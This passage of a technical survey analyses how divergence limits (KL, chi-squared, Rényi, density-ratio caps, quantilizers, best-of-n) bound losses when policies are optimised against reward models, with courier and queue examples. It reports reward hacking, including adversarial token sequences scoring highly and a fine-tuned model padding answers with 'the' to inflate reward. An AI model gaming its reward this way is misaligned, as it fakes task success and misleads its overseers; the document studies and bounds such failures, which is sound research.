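In 2024, Kwa and colleagues examined the tails of the score distributions from two open reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha. They used both models to score 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens, and used Starling to score 16,000 shorter sequences generated by the chat model Llama 2 7B. The Pythia scores on random text and the Starling scores on generated text were approximately normal, and therefore light-tailed. The Starling scores on random text were ambiguous, with one outlier that could indicate a heavy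 tail.

Sampling rarely reaches the extremes, so they also ran an adversarial search for token sequences that Starling scores highly. The best one scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for ordinary output, and the chat model gave it a log probability of about −1,340. A policy that produced this sequence 1% of the time would have a KL of 13.35 nats and gain only about 0.02 in average reward. The search covered a tiny fraction of possible texts, so it doesn't rule out better sequences.

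Later measurements mostly agree. *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search* (2026) examines 5,000 scores for each of two partial answers to a competition mathematics problem and finds that the upper tail closely follows a truncated normal curve. *BEACON* (2025) reports that scores from a Nemotron reward model were roughly normal when combined across prompts, but this hid outliers on some prompts.

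*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) has the largest of these datasets, with 10,000 responses per problem scored by six newer reward models. The paper fits several standard curves to the scores on one set of mathematics problems. For wrong answers scored by an 8-billion-parameter Skywork model, a normal curve passed the goodness-of-fit test on about 9% of problems. A Student-t curve, which allows heavier tails, did no better, but a skewed normal curve passed on 41%. The departures from a normal curve in these scores therefore seem to come mainly from asymmetry.

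A reward model with light tails can still be unsafe to optimise hard. In 71% of the cases that Yano and colleagues examined, correct answers had the higher average score but wrong answers had the larger variance, so a wrong answer becomes more likely to have the top score as the number of samples grows. On the problems where this kind of reward hacking occurred, best-of-n accuracy with the same Skywork model fell from 15.7% at 32 samples to 4.9% at 8,192. The KL from the reference is at most 2.5 nats at 32 samples and 8 nats at 8,192, so this drop in accuracy happens at large divergences.

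Deliberate attacks can also produce heavier tails. Zhang and colleagues agree that common open reward models usually look light-tailed on ordinary prompts. But they also trained a policy, with a KL penalty, to attack a Skywork reward model by feeding it token sequences directly, including sequences that make no sense as text. The policy's scores had a heavier upper tail than a normal distribution, and the score from a separate reward model first rose and then fell. This doesn't show that the theorem's condition is met, because the theorem depends on the tail under the reference policy, not the trained one.

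Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, found that such measurements can be unreliable. The paper estimated the tail index, which is positive for power-law tails and zero for exponential ones. With 2,000 prompts, adding noise to a language model's inputs seemed to raise the tail index of its toxicity scores by 0.28. With 30,000 prompts, the difference was 0.009. The estimates also depended on the scale used for the scores. Toxicity probabilities between 0 and 1 gave estimates of about 0.9 to 1.2, which wrongly suggested very heavy tails, while converting the same scores to log-odds gave estimates near or slightly below zero. Zhou points out that Kwa and colleagues did not check whether their estimates were stable in this way.

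A larger sample would help, but only up to a point. In the courier example, the new policy raises the probability of accidents that happen once in a trillion shifts under the reference policy. A sample of 16,000 shifts almost certainly contains none of them, so any conclusion about that part of the tail is extrapolated from milder outcomes.

### Finite outputs and very large bounds

A language model with a limited output length can produce only finitely many texts, so its reward must have a maximum. Kwa and colleagues concede that such a reward cannot be heavy-tailed in the technical sense. They call it effectively heavy-tailed if it reaches large enough values and a heavy-tailed distribution describes it well over its range.

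No courier can do 10²⁰ dollars of damage either. Suppose we cap the cost at $1 trillion, so every larger cost in the example becomes $1 trillion. The bound from the previous section now applies, and at 0.00174 nats it limits the rise in expected cost to about $30 billion a shift. This limit is too loose to be useful for a courier whose expected cost is $2. To guarantee a rise of less than $1, the KL limit would have to be below 3 × 10⁻¹¹ nats, because a divergence of that size is enough to raise the probability of the maximum cost from 10⁻²⁴ to 10⁻¹², which adds about $1 to the expected cost.

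In a training run by Kwa and colleagues, the reward also had a maximum, because responses were limited to 256 tokens. They fine-tuned a Pythia 1B model, treated a reward model's score as true quality, and added an artificial heavy-tailed error that depended on how often the word "the" appeared. The software adjusted the KL penalty to aim for a KL of 0.5. The reward still passed one billion as the model filled its answers with "the".

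### Clipping the reward

Engineers can also impose a bound by clipping, which replaces every reward beyond a chosen limit with the limit itself. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that clipping would have prevented the failure in their training run. The extreme rewards there were errors, so ignoring them would have lost nothing of value. They also cite Atari games, where researchers routinely clip changes in score to between −1 and 1.

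Clipping has to apply to each outcome separately. Kwa and colleagues argue that the problem gets worse if the designer instead caps the average reward, by passing it through a bounded function before subtracting the KL penalty. Once the average is near the cap, there is little more reward to gain, so the best way left to improve the objective is to reduce the KL divergence. That favours policies that get enormous rewards very rarely and otherwise behave like the reference policy.

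When the extreme outcomes are real, clipping limits the training signal but not the harm. Suppose the dispatch app records any cost above $100 as $100. The change that made million-dollar accidents more common raises the average recorded cost by about one cent, while the real cost rises by $200. If the new policy also brings in two cents more in fees per shift, it scores better than the old one. A KL penalty of $1 per nat subtracts less than a fifth of a cent, so the new policy still scores better.

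Kwa and colleagues make the same point about an agent that trades stocks. Financial returns are heavy-tailed, and an agent with clipped rewards has no incentive to distinguish a large loss from a ruinous one. The single-decision bound limits the loss in clipped reward but not how much money the owner can lose. To protect the money, we need either a limit on the losses themselves or a divergence that penalizes large density ratios more heavily, such as chi-squared or a Rényi divergence of order above 1.

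## Conditions that can replace a bounded reward

A limit on divergence can limit the loss in outcomes even when the reward is unbounded, if it keeps rare, extreme outcomes from dominating the average. The heavier the tails of the outcome distribution under the reference policy, the stricter the divergence measure must be. A cap on the density ratio between the two policies is strict enough for any non-negative loss whose average under the reference policy is finite.

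### Light tails with a KL limit

For light tails, the main tool is the Donsker–Varadhan inequality. For any function h of the outcome,

E_new[h] ≤ KL + ln E_ref[e^h],

where E_new and E_ref are averages under the new and reference policies, and KL runs from new to reference. To prove it, multiply the reference's probability of each outcome by e^h and rescale, which gives a third distribution. The KL from the new policy to this third distribution works out as KL − E_new[h] + ln E_ref[e^h]. Since no KL is negative, the inequality follows.

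Now let X be the outcome, m its average under the reference, and h = λ(X − m) for some positive λ. Dividing by λ gives

E_new[X] − m ≤ (KL + ln E_ref[e^(λ(X − m))]) / λ.

An outcome is sub-Gaussian with parameter s if the logarithm on the right is at most λ²s²/2 for every λ, positive or negative. A normal distribution with standard deviation s meets this condition exactly. The right-hand side is then at most KL/λ + λs²/2, which is smallest at λ = √(2 KL)/s. Negative values of λ give the same limit on the other side, so

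|E_new[X] − E_ref[X]| ≤ √(2 s² KL).

Mroueh applies this inequality to language models, with Apoorva Nitsure as co-author of the 2026 conference version. If a courier's daily takings are normal with a standard deviation of $50, a KL of 0.02 nats limits the average loss to $10 a day. A policy that lowers every day's takings by $10 has a KL of exactly 0.02, so no better bound exists for this case. An outcome with a finite range R is always sub-Gaussian with s = R/2, which gives the earlier limit of R × √(KL/2).

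Exponential tails are too heavy for this condition, but Mroueh also covers "sub-gamma" outcomes. Their limit has an extra term, c × KL, where c measures the scale of the tail. For the exponential cost with a mean of $2, both s and c are 2. At 0.00174 nats, the formula gives a limit of 12.2 cents on the rise in expected cost, and the true maximum is 12.0 cents. At 1 nat, the limit is $4.83 and the true maximum is $4.29.

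If the KL is taken from the reference policy to the new policy instead, the same proof works only if the outcomes have light tails under the new policy. That is much harder to know in advance, because the new policy's extreme outcomes are what we are worried about.

If the cost has a heavy upper tail, E_ref[e^(λX)] is infinite for every positive λ, and the inequality gives no limit on the rise in cost.

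### Finite variance with a chi-squared limit

A chi-squared limit can handle the courier's lognormal cost, because its variance is finite. Let w be the density ratio of the new policy to the reference. Its average under the reference is 1, so

E_new[X] − m = E_ref[(w − 1)(X − m)].

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the right-hand side is at most the square root of E_ref[(w − 1)²] × E_ref[(X − m)²]. The first factor is the chi-squared divergence and the second is the variance, so

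|E_new[X] − E_ref[X]| ≤ √(variance × chi-squared).

At the courier's junction, the variance of the reward under the reference policy is 0.9 × 0.1 × ($10)² = 9, and the chi-squared divergence of the 80/20 policy is 0.111. Their product is 1, and its square root gives a limit of $1, which equals the actual loss.

The lognormal cost has a variance of 4.67, so a chi-squared limit of 0.01 allows the expected cost to rise by at most 22 cents. The earlier change that made million-dollar costs more common has a KL divergence of only 0.009 nats but a chi-squared divergence of about 10³⁵.

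A chi-squared limit holds back rare successes as strictly as rare disasters, so it is most useful when the reference is already fairly capable.

### Correlated proxy rewards

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) uses chi-squared divergence to bound the damage from training on a proxy, a measurable reward that stands in for the true one. It assumes that the two rewards are positively correlated across the states and actions that the reference policy visits, but the proxy can be badly wrong elsewhere.

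Measure both rewards in standard deviations from their averages under the reference. The proxy then equals r times the true reward plus an error with mean zero and variance 1 − r². By the chi-squared bound, a new policy can raise the average error by at most √((1 − r²) × chi-squared), and any further gain in the proxy has to come from the true reward. Hence

true gain ≥ (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × chi-squared)) / r.

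For example, if r is 0.8 and the chi-squared divergence is 0.25, the error can account for at most 0.3 standard deviations of proxy gain. If the proxy rises by 0.4, the true reward must rise by at least 0.125. If the proxy doesn't rise at all, the true reward may fall by up to 0.375.

The bound is a reason to subtract a penalty proportional to √((1 − r²) × chi-squared) from the proxy reward. As *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) points out, this keeps the policy closer to the reference when the correlation r is weak. Laidlaw and colleagues don't promise that training will find a policy with a positive bound, but designers can test whether a given policy has one. The test requires an estimate of r, which takes at least some measurements of the true reward under the reference.

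The chi-squared divergence in this theorem compares how often the two policies visit each state and take each action there. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that almost no penalty that compares only the action probabilities in each state can guarantee a lower bound on the true reward in general. In one of their simulations, a policy controls insulin doses for a patient with diabetes, and the proxy puts too much weight on the price of insulin. The trained policy gives slightly less insulin at each step, so its action probabilities stay close to the reference policy's, but the patient's glucose ends up far outside the healthy range. For a chatbot that writes one response per prompt, the two ways of measuring divergence give the same result.

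They compared several penalties in five environments, with five training runs per setting. The table gives each method's median true reward at its best penalty strength. Higher is better, and the traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

| Environment | Reference | No penalty | KL on actions | Chi-squared on actions | KL on visits | Chi-squared on visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.29 | −1.25 | −1.15 |
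| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −12.29 | −11.73 | −11.17 |
| Glucose control | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −74.8 | −48.9 | −47.6 |
| Tomato-watering gridworld | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 6.24 | 6.86 | 9.17 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | same as actions | same as actions |

For glucose, nearly all of the improvement came from comparing visits instead of actions. Chi-squared did only slightly better than KL there, and it made a big difference only in the gridworld. The experiments are therefore stronger evidence for comparing visits than for using chi-squared. A designer who can't measure the true reward couldn't choose the best penalty strength the way the experiments did. The software also estimated the visit divergences with a neural network trained to tell the two policies apart, so the theorem's guarantee doesn't automatically apply to the trained policies.

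### Rényi limits for heavier tails

If the variance is infinite, we can use a Rényi divergence of order above 2. Hölder's inequality, which generalises Cauchy–Schwarz, gives for any non-negative cost C

E_new[C] ≤ e^(D(a − 1)/a) × (E_ref[C^k])^(1/k), with k = a/(a − 1),

where D is the Rényi divergence of order a from new to reference. At order 2, k is 2 and the average squared cost has to be finite. At order 3, it is enough for the average of C^1.5 to be finite, and k approaches 1 as the order rises. Heavier tails therefore need higher orders.

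This formula bounds the expected cost, but it doesn't imply that a tiny divergence means a tiny loss, because even at D = 0 the right-hand side is usually larger than the reference's expected cost. Applying Hölder's inequality to w − 1 instead of w fixes this, but the bound then uses a less familiar divergence, the average of |w − 1|^a under the reference.

Zhang and colleagues prove a different bound, for "sub-Weibull" outcomes, whose probability of straying from the average by more than t falls at least as fast as e^(−(t/K)^θ), up to a factor of 2, for some scale K. A θ of 2 corresponds to sub-Gaussian tails and 1 to exponential ones, while values below 1 allow heavy tails. For any order a above 1, the new policy's average reward exceeds the reference's by at most

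S × (2^(1/θ) × (D + B)^(1/θ) + 2),

where S measures the scale of the outcomes and B is a constant that depends on a and θ. The condition on the tails is two-sided, so the same limit holds for losses.

Every sub-Weibull outcome has a finite variance, so the simpler chi-squared bound also applies. The chi-squared bound is better for small divergences, because the sub-Weibull theorem with θ = ½ and a = 2 allows a change of more than 8S even when the two policies are identical. The theorem is better for large divergences, because its limit grows only as a power of D, while chi-squared equals e^D − 1 at order 2 and so grows exponentially with D.

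Zhang and colleagues also derive the best policy under a Rényi limit. This policy gives zero probability to every response with a reward below some threshold t, and multiplies the probability of each remaining response by a factor proportional to (reward − t)^(1/(a − 1)). At order a = 2, a response twice as far above the threshold gets twice the factor. Under a KL penalty with b = 1, by comparison, ten extra points of reward multiply the factor by about 22,000.

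In their first experiment, they fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model against a small proxy reward model and used a stronger Skywork model to judge the results. They made the proxy's tails heavier by raising the size of each score to the power 6, 8 or 10 while keeping its sign, which preserves the ranking of responses. They trained for up to 1,500 steps and evaluated the model on 128 held-out prompts every 10 steps. With a KL penalty and the heavier tails, the judge's scores rose and then collapsed as the policy moved away from the reference. With Rényi penalties of orders 2 to 10, the scores generally rose and then levelled off.

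The second experiment, the token-sequence attack on a Skywork reward model described earlier, used 5,000 prompts and eight responses per prompt. Rényi penalties of orders 2 and 4 produced lighter upper tails than the KL penalty, and the score from the separate reward model levelled off instead of falling.

These results fit the theory, but the penalty coefficient was 1 throughout. Rényi divergence never falls as the order rises, so the same coefficient is a stronger penalty at order 10 than at order 1. Some of the improvement may come from this extra strength, which a larger KL coefficient would also provide.

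### A cap on the density ratio

If no outcome is more than M times likelier under the new policy than under the reference, then for any non-negative cost C

E_new[C] = E_ref[w × C] ≤ M × E_ref[C].

The proof requires the cost to have a finite average under the reference, but not a finite variance or a maximum. The outcome loss is at most (M − 1) times the reference's expected cost, so that expected cost has to be low for the limit to be useful. If accidents under the reference cost an average of $2 per shift, M = 10 guarantees an average cost of at most $20 per shift. Guaranteeing a rise of at most 10% requires M = 1.1.

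Quantilizers have such a cap by design. Jessica Taylor proposed them at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) as a safer alternative to agents that always choose the best-scoring action. A 0.1-quantilizer ranks the actions in a base distribution, such as those a human might take, by expected utility and picks at random from the top tenth. No action becomes more than 10 times as likely as under the base distribution, so the quantilizer's expected cost is at most 10 times that of the base distribution, according to MIRI's *New paper* (2015). For a 0.01-quantilizer, the factor is 100.

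Quantilizing is also the best strategy with this guarantee. Suppose we want expected cost to rise by a factor of at most 10 for every non-negative cost function. For each action, there is a cost function that is positive for that action and zero for all others, so no action may become more than ten times as likely. The highest expected utility then comes from giving the best actions ten times their old probability until the total reaches 1, which is what a 0.1-quantilizer does. The quantilizer is also the limit of the Rényi-constrained optimum as the order a goes to infinity, because the factor (reward − t)^(1/(a − 1)) becomes the same for every response above the threshold t.

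The guarantee requires that hidden costs never be negative. Carey's *When to use quantilization* (2019) shows that if actions can have unlimited hidden benefits as well as unlimited hidden costs, the loss is unlimited for every quantilizer that departs from the base distribution at all. Suppose that a tenth of a courier's usual actions each lose $1,000 in a way the utility function ignores, and another tenth each gain $1,000. The reference breaks even, but a 0.1-quantilizer might choose only from the first group and lose $1,000 every time. The amounts could be any size, so the loss has no limit. The cap still limits the expected losses to ten times the reference's, but it doesn't preserve the gains that offset them.

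Carey also points out that quantilizing isn't always worthwhile. The guaranteed limit on hidden harm doubles each time the chosen fraction halves, so if utility rises only slightly among the better actions, imitating the base distribution is safer and nearly as good. MIRI mentions that repeated decisions are also a problem. If an action can become at most 10 times as likely at each of two independent decisions, a particular pair of actions can become 100 times as likely.

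### Best-of-n sampling

Best-of-n sampling has a cap of M = n. A response can only be selected if it is among the n draws, and the probability of that is at most n times its probability in a single draw. This holds for any reward model, so the expected harm from best-of-16 is at most 16 times the reference policy's, even if the reward model scores harmful responses higher.

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) gives the exact probability that best-of-n selects a given response when no two responses have the same reward. If F is the probability that a single draw scores no higher than the response, and G the probability that it scores strictly lower, best-of-n selects the response with probability Fⁿ − Gⁿ. For a rare response near the top of the ranking, this is close to the cap of n times its original probability, F − G.

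The KL of best-of-n is at most ln n − (n − 1)/n, though some papers treat this limit as the exact value. With two equally likely responses, the KL can't exceed ln 2, or 0.69 nats, however large n is, while the formula grows without bound. The formula is accurate when the model is unlikely to produce the same response twice among the n draws.

Best-of-n can also be used to compare the bounds on a light-tailed reward. If the reward is normal under the reference, the best of 16 draws is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. The KL is at most 1.84 nats, which gives a sub-Gaussian limit of 1.92 standard deviations. Mroueh shows that the chi-squared divergence is at most (n − 1)²/(2n − 1), or 7.26 here, which gives a limit of 2.69 standard deviations. The KL bound is therefore tighter for a normal reward, and the gap widens with n. At n = 1,000, the limits are 3.4 and 22 standard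 deviations.

### The courier's accidents under each limit

The earlier accident cost, which exceeds t dollars with probability 1/t², has a mean of $2 and an infinite variance. For this cost, the table shows each method's upper bound on the expected cost when the divergence is at most 1 nat. The last column gives the divergence for the earlier policy change that raised the probability of million-dollar accidents from 10⁻¹² to 10⁻⁴ and added $200 to the expected cost.

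| Limit, from new to reference | What the cost must satisfy | Guaranteed maximum | Size of the million-dollar change |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL at most 1 nat | light upper tail | none | 0.0017 nats |
| Rényi order 2 at most 1 nat | finite variance | none | 9.2 nats |
| Rényi order 3 at most 1 nat | finite average of cost^1.5 | $4.91 | 13.8 nats |
| Density ratio at most e, or 2.72 | finite average | $5.44 | ratio of 100 million |

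The order-3 figure comes from Hölder's inequality. The average of cost^1.5 is 4, so the limit is 4^(2/3) × e^(2/3) = $4.91. The sub-Weibull theorem doesn't apply, because a tail of 1/t² falls more slowly than any sub-Weibull tail.

A ratio cap of e also keeps the order-3 divergence within 1 nat, so $4.91 is a valid limit in the last row too. The true maximum there is $3.30, because the worst policy under a ratio cap of M chooses only from the costliest 1/M of shifts, which average 2√M dollars for this cost. A 0.1-quantilizer has a ratio cap of 10, so if its utility function happened to rank the costliest shifts highest, it would cost $6.32 a shift, well below its guarantee of $20.

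Best-of-16 multiplies no outcome's probability by more than 16, so it can be fairly safe even when its KL divergence from the reference is large. If each plan for a shift determines its accident cost, and a badly flawed score always picks the costliest of 16 plans, the expected cost is about $7.15 at a KL of 1.84 nats. The million-dollar change does far more damage at about a thousandth of that KL, because it multiplies the probability of some outcomes by 100 million.

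A limit on chi-squared, which is equivalent to order 2, only just fails to limit the rise in expected cost. If accidents can't cost more than $1 trillion, the variance is about 52, and a chi-squared limit of 0.01 keeps the rise below 73 cents, whereas the range-based KL bound allowed tens of billions of dollars. Without the trillion-dollar maximum, the rise is unlimited in principle, but a rise of $10 would require accidents costing around 10²¹⁷² dollars.

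These stricter limits are hard to verify by sampling. If a trial of the million-dollar policy contains no such accident, the estimated chi-squared divergence will be close to zero, although the true value is 10,000. Quantilizers and best-of-n avoid this problem because their limits follow from how they choose actions.

### Costs that build up in a queue

Some costs have no maximum because they accumulate. Suppose a depot's backlog under the reference policy grows by one parcel with probability 40% at each step and otherwise shrinks by one, unless it is already empty. The average backlog is 2 parcels. A policy that raises the probability of growth to 45% raises the average to 4.5, and at 50% the expected backlog grows without limit. If each action determines whether the backlog grows or shrinks, the 50% policy differs from the reference by a TV of only 0.1 and a KL of 0.02 nats at each step.

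Dai and Gluzman (2020), in *Queueing Network Controls via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, prove a bound for systems with unbounded cost by replacing the maximum cost with a Lyapunov function V. This function of the state is at least 1 everywhere and, under the reference policy, shrinks on average by a fixed proportion at each step, except in a finite set of states. The cost has to stay below V. If such a function exists, the reference policy has a stable long-run distribution of states, and V has a finite average under that distribution.

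For the depot, V = 2 × 1.22^(backlog) works. Whenever there is a backlog, the average value of V after the next step is (0.4 × 1.22 + 0.6/1.22) × V, or about 0.98V. V does not shrink when the depot is empty. Under the 50/50 policy, the average after a step from a backlog is about 1.02V, so V grows.

The distance between the policies, D, also uses V. Suppose the new policy makes a single decision in some state and the reference makes all the later ones. This changes the expected number of later visits to each state. Take the absolute size of each change, weight it by V at the state visited divided by V at the starting state, and add them up. D is the largest such total over all starting states. If D is below 1, the new policy also has a stable long-run distribution, and

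rise in long-run average cost ≤ surrogate + K × D²/(1 − D).

The surrogate is the change in cost computed from the states the reference visits. K is the average of V under the reference, multiplied by the largest value of |cost − average cost|/V. Dai and Gluzman also show that the surrogate is at most K × D, so the total rise is at most K × D/(1 − D). This resembles the R × TV bound, with K in place of the range.

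In the depot example, K is about 3.6 parcels. Changing the odds to 40.25/59.75 gives a D of at most 0.09, which limits the rise in the average backlog to 0.34 parcels, compared with an actual rise of 0.06. With this choice of V, the theorem no longer applies once the odds shift by about five percentage points, although the average backlog at that point is only about 4.5 parcels.

Dai and Gluzman prove that D is small if every action's density ratio is close to 1 in every state. They use this result to justify training queue controllers with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which discourages large changes in those ratios. They report that the trained controllers consistently beat the best existing rules. But D is a maximum over infinitely many states, including backlogs that training never reaches, so ratios close to 1 in the training data don't prove that D is small.

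The theorem also assumes that each action can lead to only finitely many next states, so it does not cover an accident whose possible losses within a single step have no upper limit. Gluzman (2022), in *Processing Network Controls via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, proves further bounds for infinite state spaces and for systems in which the time between decisions varies.

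## Why the loss can grow with the square of the horizon

If a new policy differs from its reference by a TV of 0.001 at a single decision, it can lose at most a thousandth of the range of outcomes. If it differs by that much at each of a thousand decisions, it can lose more than a third of the total return, because one different action can change the states for the rest of the run and lose whatever the reference would have earned in that time. Every reward in this section lies between fixed limits, so heavy tails do not cause this loss.

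### The performance difference lemma

Suppose a shift has H junctions. For each t from 0 to H, let hybrid t be a courier that follows the new policy at the first t junctions and the reference policy at the rest. Hybrid 0 is the reference courier and hybrid H is the new one. The difference in expected return between the new courier and the reference is the sum of the H differences between neighbouring hybrids, because the expected returns of the intermediate hybrids cancel.

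Each of these differences is easy to work out. Hybrids t − 1 and t reach junction t in the same way, since both have followed the new policy so far, and both follow the reference afterwards. Only the choice at junction t differs. The gap between them is therefore the advantage of the new policy's action over the reference's average action, averaged over the states in which the new policy arrives at junction t. Adding up the gaps gives the performance difference lemma:

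return of the new policy − return of the reference = expected sum, over a run of the new policy, of the reference's advantages.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, use hybrids of this kind for costs over a fixed number of steps. The discounted version comes from Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*. Their proof telescopes along a single run. Let V be the value of a state under the reference. The advantage of the action at step t is the expected value of

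reward + g × V(next state) − V(current state).

Multiply this by g^t and add over all steps. Each V enters once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, except the V of the starting state. What remains is the discounted return of the run minus V(start). Averaged over runs of the new policy, that is the difference in expected return. If J is the expected return and the visitation weights sum to 1, the lemma reads

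J(new) − J(reference) = 1/(1 − g) × E[advantage under the reference],

where the states come from the new policy's visitation distribution and the actions from the new policy.

The lemma is an exact identity, however far apart the policies are. It is hard to use because it needs the new policy's states. Suppose some junctions are like the one in our first example, where the 80/20 courier loses $1 on average. The reference courier meets three such junctions per shift, but the new one meets five, because the shortcuts lead into a district full of them. If the two policies agree everywhere else, the new courier loses $5 a shift, while anyone who counts junctions in the old courier's logs will predict a loss of $3. (Trust-region methods work with predictions of this sort, and have to allow for the error.)

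### How far the visited states can shift

The error in that prediction depends on how much the two visitation distributions differ, and the divergence between the policies limits this.

Let D_t be the TV between the two policies' distributions over states at step t. Both start in the same way, so D_0 is zero. Let e_t be the TV between their action probabilities at step t, averaged over the states that the reference visits at that step. To get from step t to step t + 1, change one thing at a time. If both used the new policy's actions, their state distributions would be no further apart at the next step than they are now, because applying the same random rule to two distributions can't increase the TV between them. Now give the reference its own actions back. That moves its distribution over next states by at most e_t. Therefore

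D_(t+1) ≤ D_t + e_t,

and the shift at any step is at most the sum of all the earlier disagreements. If the policies differ by 0.001 at every step, the shift after 50 steps is at most 0.05.

With discounting, step t has weight (1 − g) × g^t. A disagreement at step k has that weight in the average TV, but it can displace the states at every later step, and those steps have a total weight of g^(k+1). The second weight is g/(1 − g) times the first, so

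TV between visitation distributions ≤ g/(1 − g) × average TV between the policies.

The average is over the reference's own visitation distribution. Achiam and colleagues proved this with matrix algebra in 2017 and believed it was new. *Muesli* (Hessel, Danihelka and colleagues, 2021) gives the version that uses the TV at the worst state, which follows from the averaged version because an average can't exceed a maximum.

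When g = 0.99, the factor is 99, so a courier who takes a different road at one junction in a thousand can end up making almost a tenth of the day's decisions somewhere else.

The reference's states are enough for the bound, even though the lemma requires the new policy's, because the bound assumes the worst possible outcome for any run that has left the reference's path, so nobody has to measure what the new policy does after it leaves that path.

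### From shifted states to lost return

The expected return is the average reward over all visited state-action pairs, divided by 1 − g. The two policies' distributions over these pairs can differ because the policies visit different states or because they take different actions in the same states. The difference in states contributes at most g/(1 − g) times the average TV, and the difference in actions contributes at most the average TV, so the total is at most 1/(1 − g) times the average TV.

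The bound for a single decision now applies to the pairs. If no reward is larger than Rmax in size, rewards have a range of 2 Rmax, and dividing by 1 − g gives the bound that Xu, Li and Yu (2019), in *On Value Discrepancy of Imitation Learning*, derive by these steps:

|J(new) − J(reference)| ≤ 2 Rmax/(1 − g)² × average TV.

The lemma gives the same bound more quickly if we swap the two policies. The difference in return then depends on the new policy's advantages, averaged over the reference's states. In any state, the discounted future reward lies between −Rmax/(1 − g) and Rmax/(1 − g), so switching from one policy's action to the other's can change it by at most 2 Rmax/(1 − g) times the TV in that state. Averaging over states and dividing by 1 − g gives the bound.

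The table shows what this means for rewards between −1 and 1. Pinsker's inequality gives the last column.

| g | Effective horizon | Factor on the average TV | Largest loss possible anyway | Vacuous from an average TV of | Corresponding average KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 200 | 20 | 0.1 | 0.02 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 20,000 | 200 | 0.01 | 0.0002 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 2,000,000 | 2,000 | 0.001 | 0.000002 |

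The bound becomes vacuous when the average TV reaches 1 − g, which is one expected disagreement per effective horizon. At g = 0.99 this threshold is 0.01, and our 80/20 courier, with a TV of 0.1 at each junction, is at ten times that. To guarantee a loss of at most 1% of the range at the same g, the average TV would have to be 0.0001 or less, or about 0.00000002 nats of KL per decision.

Kakade and Langford multiply all values by 1 − g, which keeps them between zero and the largest reward. This rescaling leaves the bound with only one factor of 1/(1 − g), but it doesn't make the problem easier.

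### A slip that lasts

One factor of the horizon comes from the chance that the policy has left the usual path, which accumulates with every decision. The other comes from the reward that each departure puts at risk, which is everything the reference would still have earned in that run. Doubling the length of a run doubles both the number of decisions at which the policy can depart and, on average, the reward at risk at each one, so the possible loss can be four times as large.

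A small example shows that the loss can grow with the square of the horizon. The reference policy receives a reward of 1 at every step. The new policy acts the same way, except that at each step it has a 0.001 probability of taking an action that leads to a state with no reward and no exit. The total variation distance between the two policies is 0.001 in every state on the reference policy's path.

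The new policy makes its first slip at step t with probability 0.001 × 0.999^(t−1), and then loses that step's reward and all later ones, H − t + 1 in total. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) uses the same sum to explain how errors compound for a learner that is completely lost after its first mistake. It works out as

loss = H − (0.999 + 0.999² + … + 0.999^H).

The performance difference lemma gives the same sum. A slip at step t has an advantage of −(H − t + 1) under the reference, and the new policy is still on the path at step t with probability 0.999^(t−1). After a slip, no action earns any reward, so every later advantage is zero.

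| Steps | Return of the reference | Loss of the new policy | Share lost | Loss if each slip cost only one step's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0.055 | 0.5% | 0.01 |
| 100 | 100 | 4.9 | 4.9% | 0.1 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 368 | 37% | 1 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 9,001 | 90% | 10 |

Increasing the run from 10 steps to 100 multiplies the loss by about 89, close to the hundredfold increase that exact quadratic growth would give. Going from 100 steps to 1,000 multiplies it by 75, and going from 1,000 to 10,000 by only 24. As long as a slip is unlikely within the run, the loss is about 0.001 × H²/2, where the division by 2 reflects that a slip at a random moment leaves, on average, half of the run still to come. Growth slows once most runs contain a slip, because the new policy can't lose more than the reference policy's total reward.

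The loss in the discounted version comes very close to the general bound. At g = 0.99, the reference's return is 100 and the new policy's is 90.9, a loss of 9.1. Rewards between 0 and 1 have half the range of rewards between −1 and 1, so the factor in the bound is 10,000 and the limit is 10. The ratio of the loss to the limit gets even closer to 1 as the slip probability shrinks. Therefore, no proof can improve the exponent or the constant in a bound that depends only on the average TV.

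A limit on the TV in every state gives a slightly tighter bound. If the two policies share their random draws, as in the maximal coupling for a single decision, they stay in the same state as long as they have agreed so far, and they agree again with probability at least 0.999. Their rewards can differ at step t only if they have disagreed by then, which happens with probability at most 1 − 0.999^t. Adding this up over the run gives exactly the loss in the slip example, so with rewards between 0 and 1, no policy within a TV of 0.001 in every state can lose more. Kakade and Langford use the same expression, 1 − (1 − a)^t, for a policy that picks its action from a second policy with probability a at every step.

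This version never becomes vacuous. With a TV of at most 0.01 in every state and g = 0.99, it limits the loss to about 50 out of 100, while the bound based on the average allows the full 100. The bound based on the average is looser because adding up the disagreements counts some runs twice, even though a run can leave the path only once. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) makes a similar correction for a related problem, predicting values with a faulty model of the environment. It attributes the vacuousness of the standard bounds there at large discount factors to loose treatment of compounding probabilities.

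### Ross and Bagnell's example

The loss can also grow with the square of the horizon in imitation learning, where a program learns to copy an expert from recorded demonstrations. The expert is the reference policy and the copy is the new one. The simplest method, behavioural cloning, treats each recorded decision as a separate prediction problem. If the expert always takes the same action in a given state, the copy's error rate in that state equals the TV between the two policies.

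Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved an upper limit that grows with the square of the horizon. As Ross, Gordon and Bagnell restate it, if the copy makes a mistake on a fraction e of the expert's states, and each step costs between 0 and 1, then over T steps
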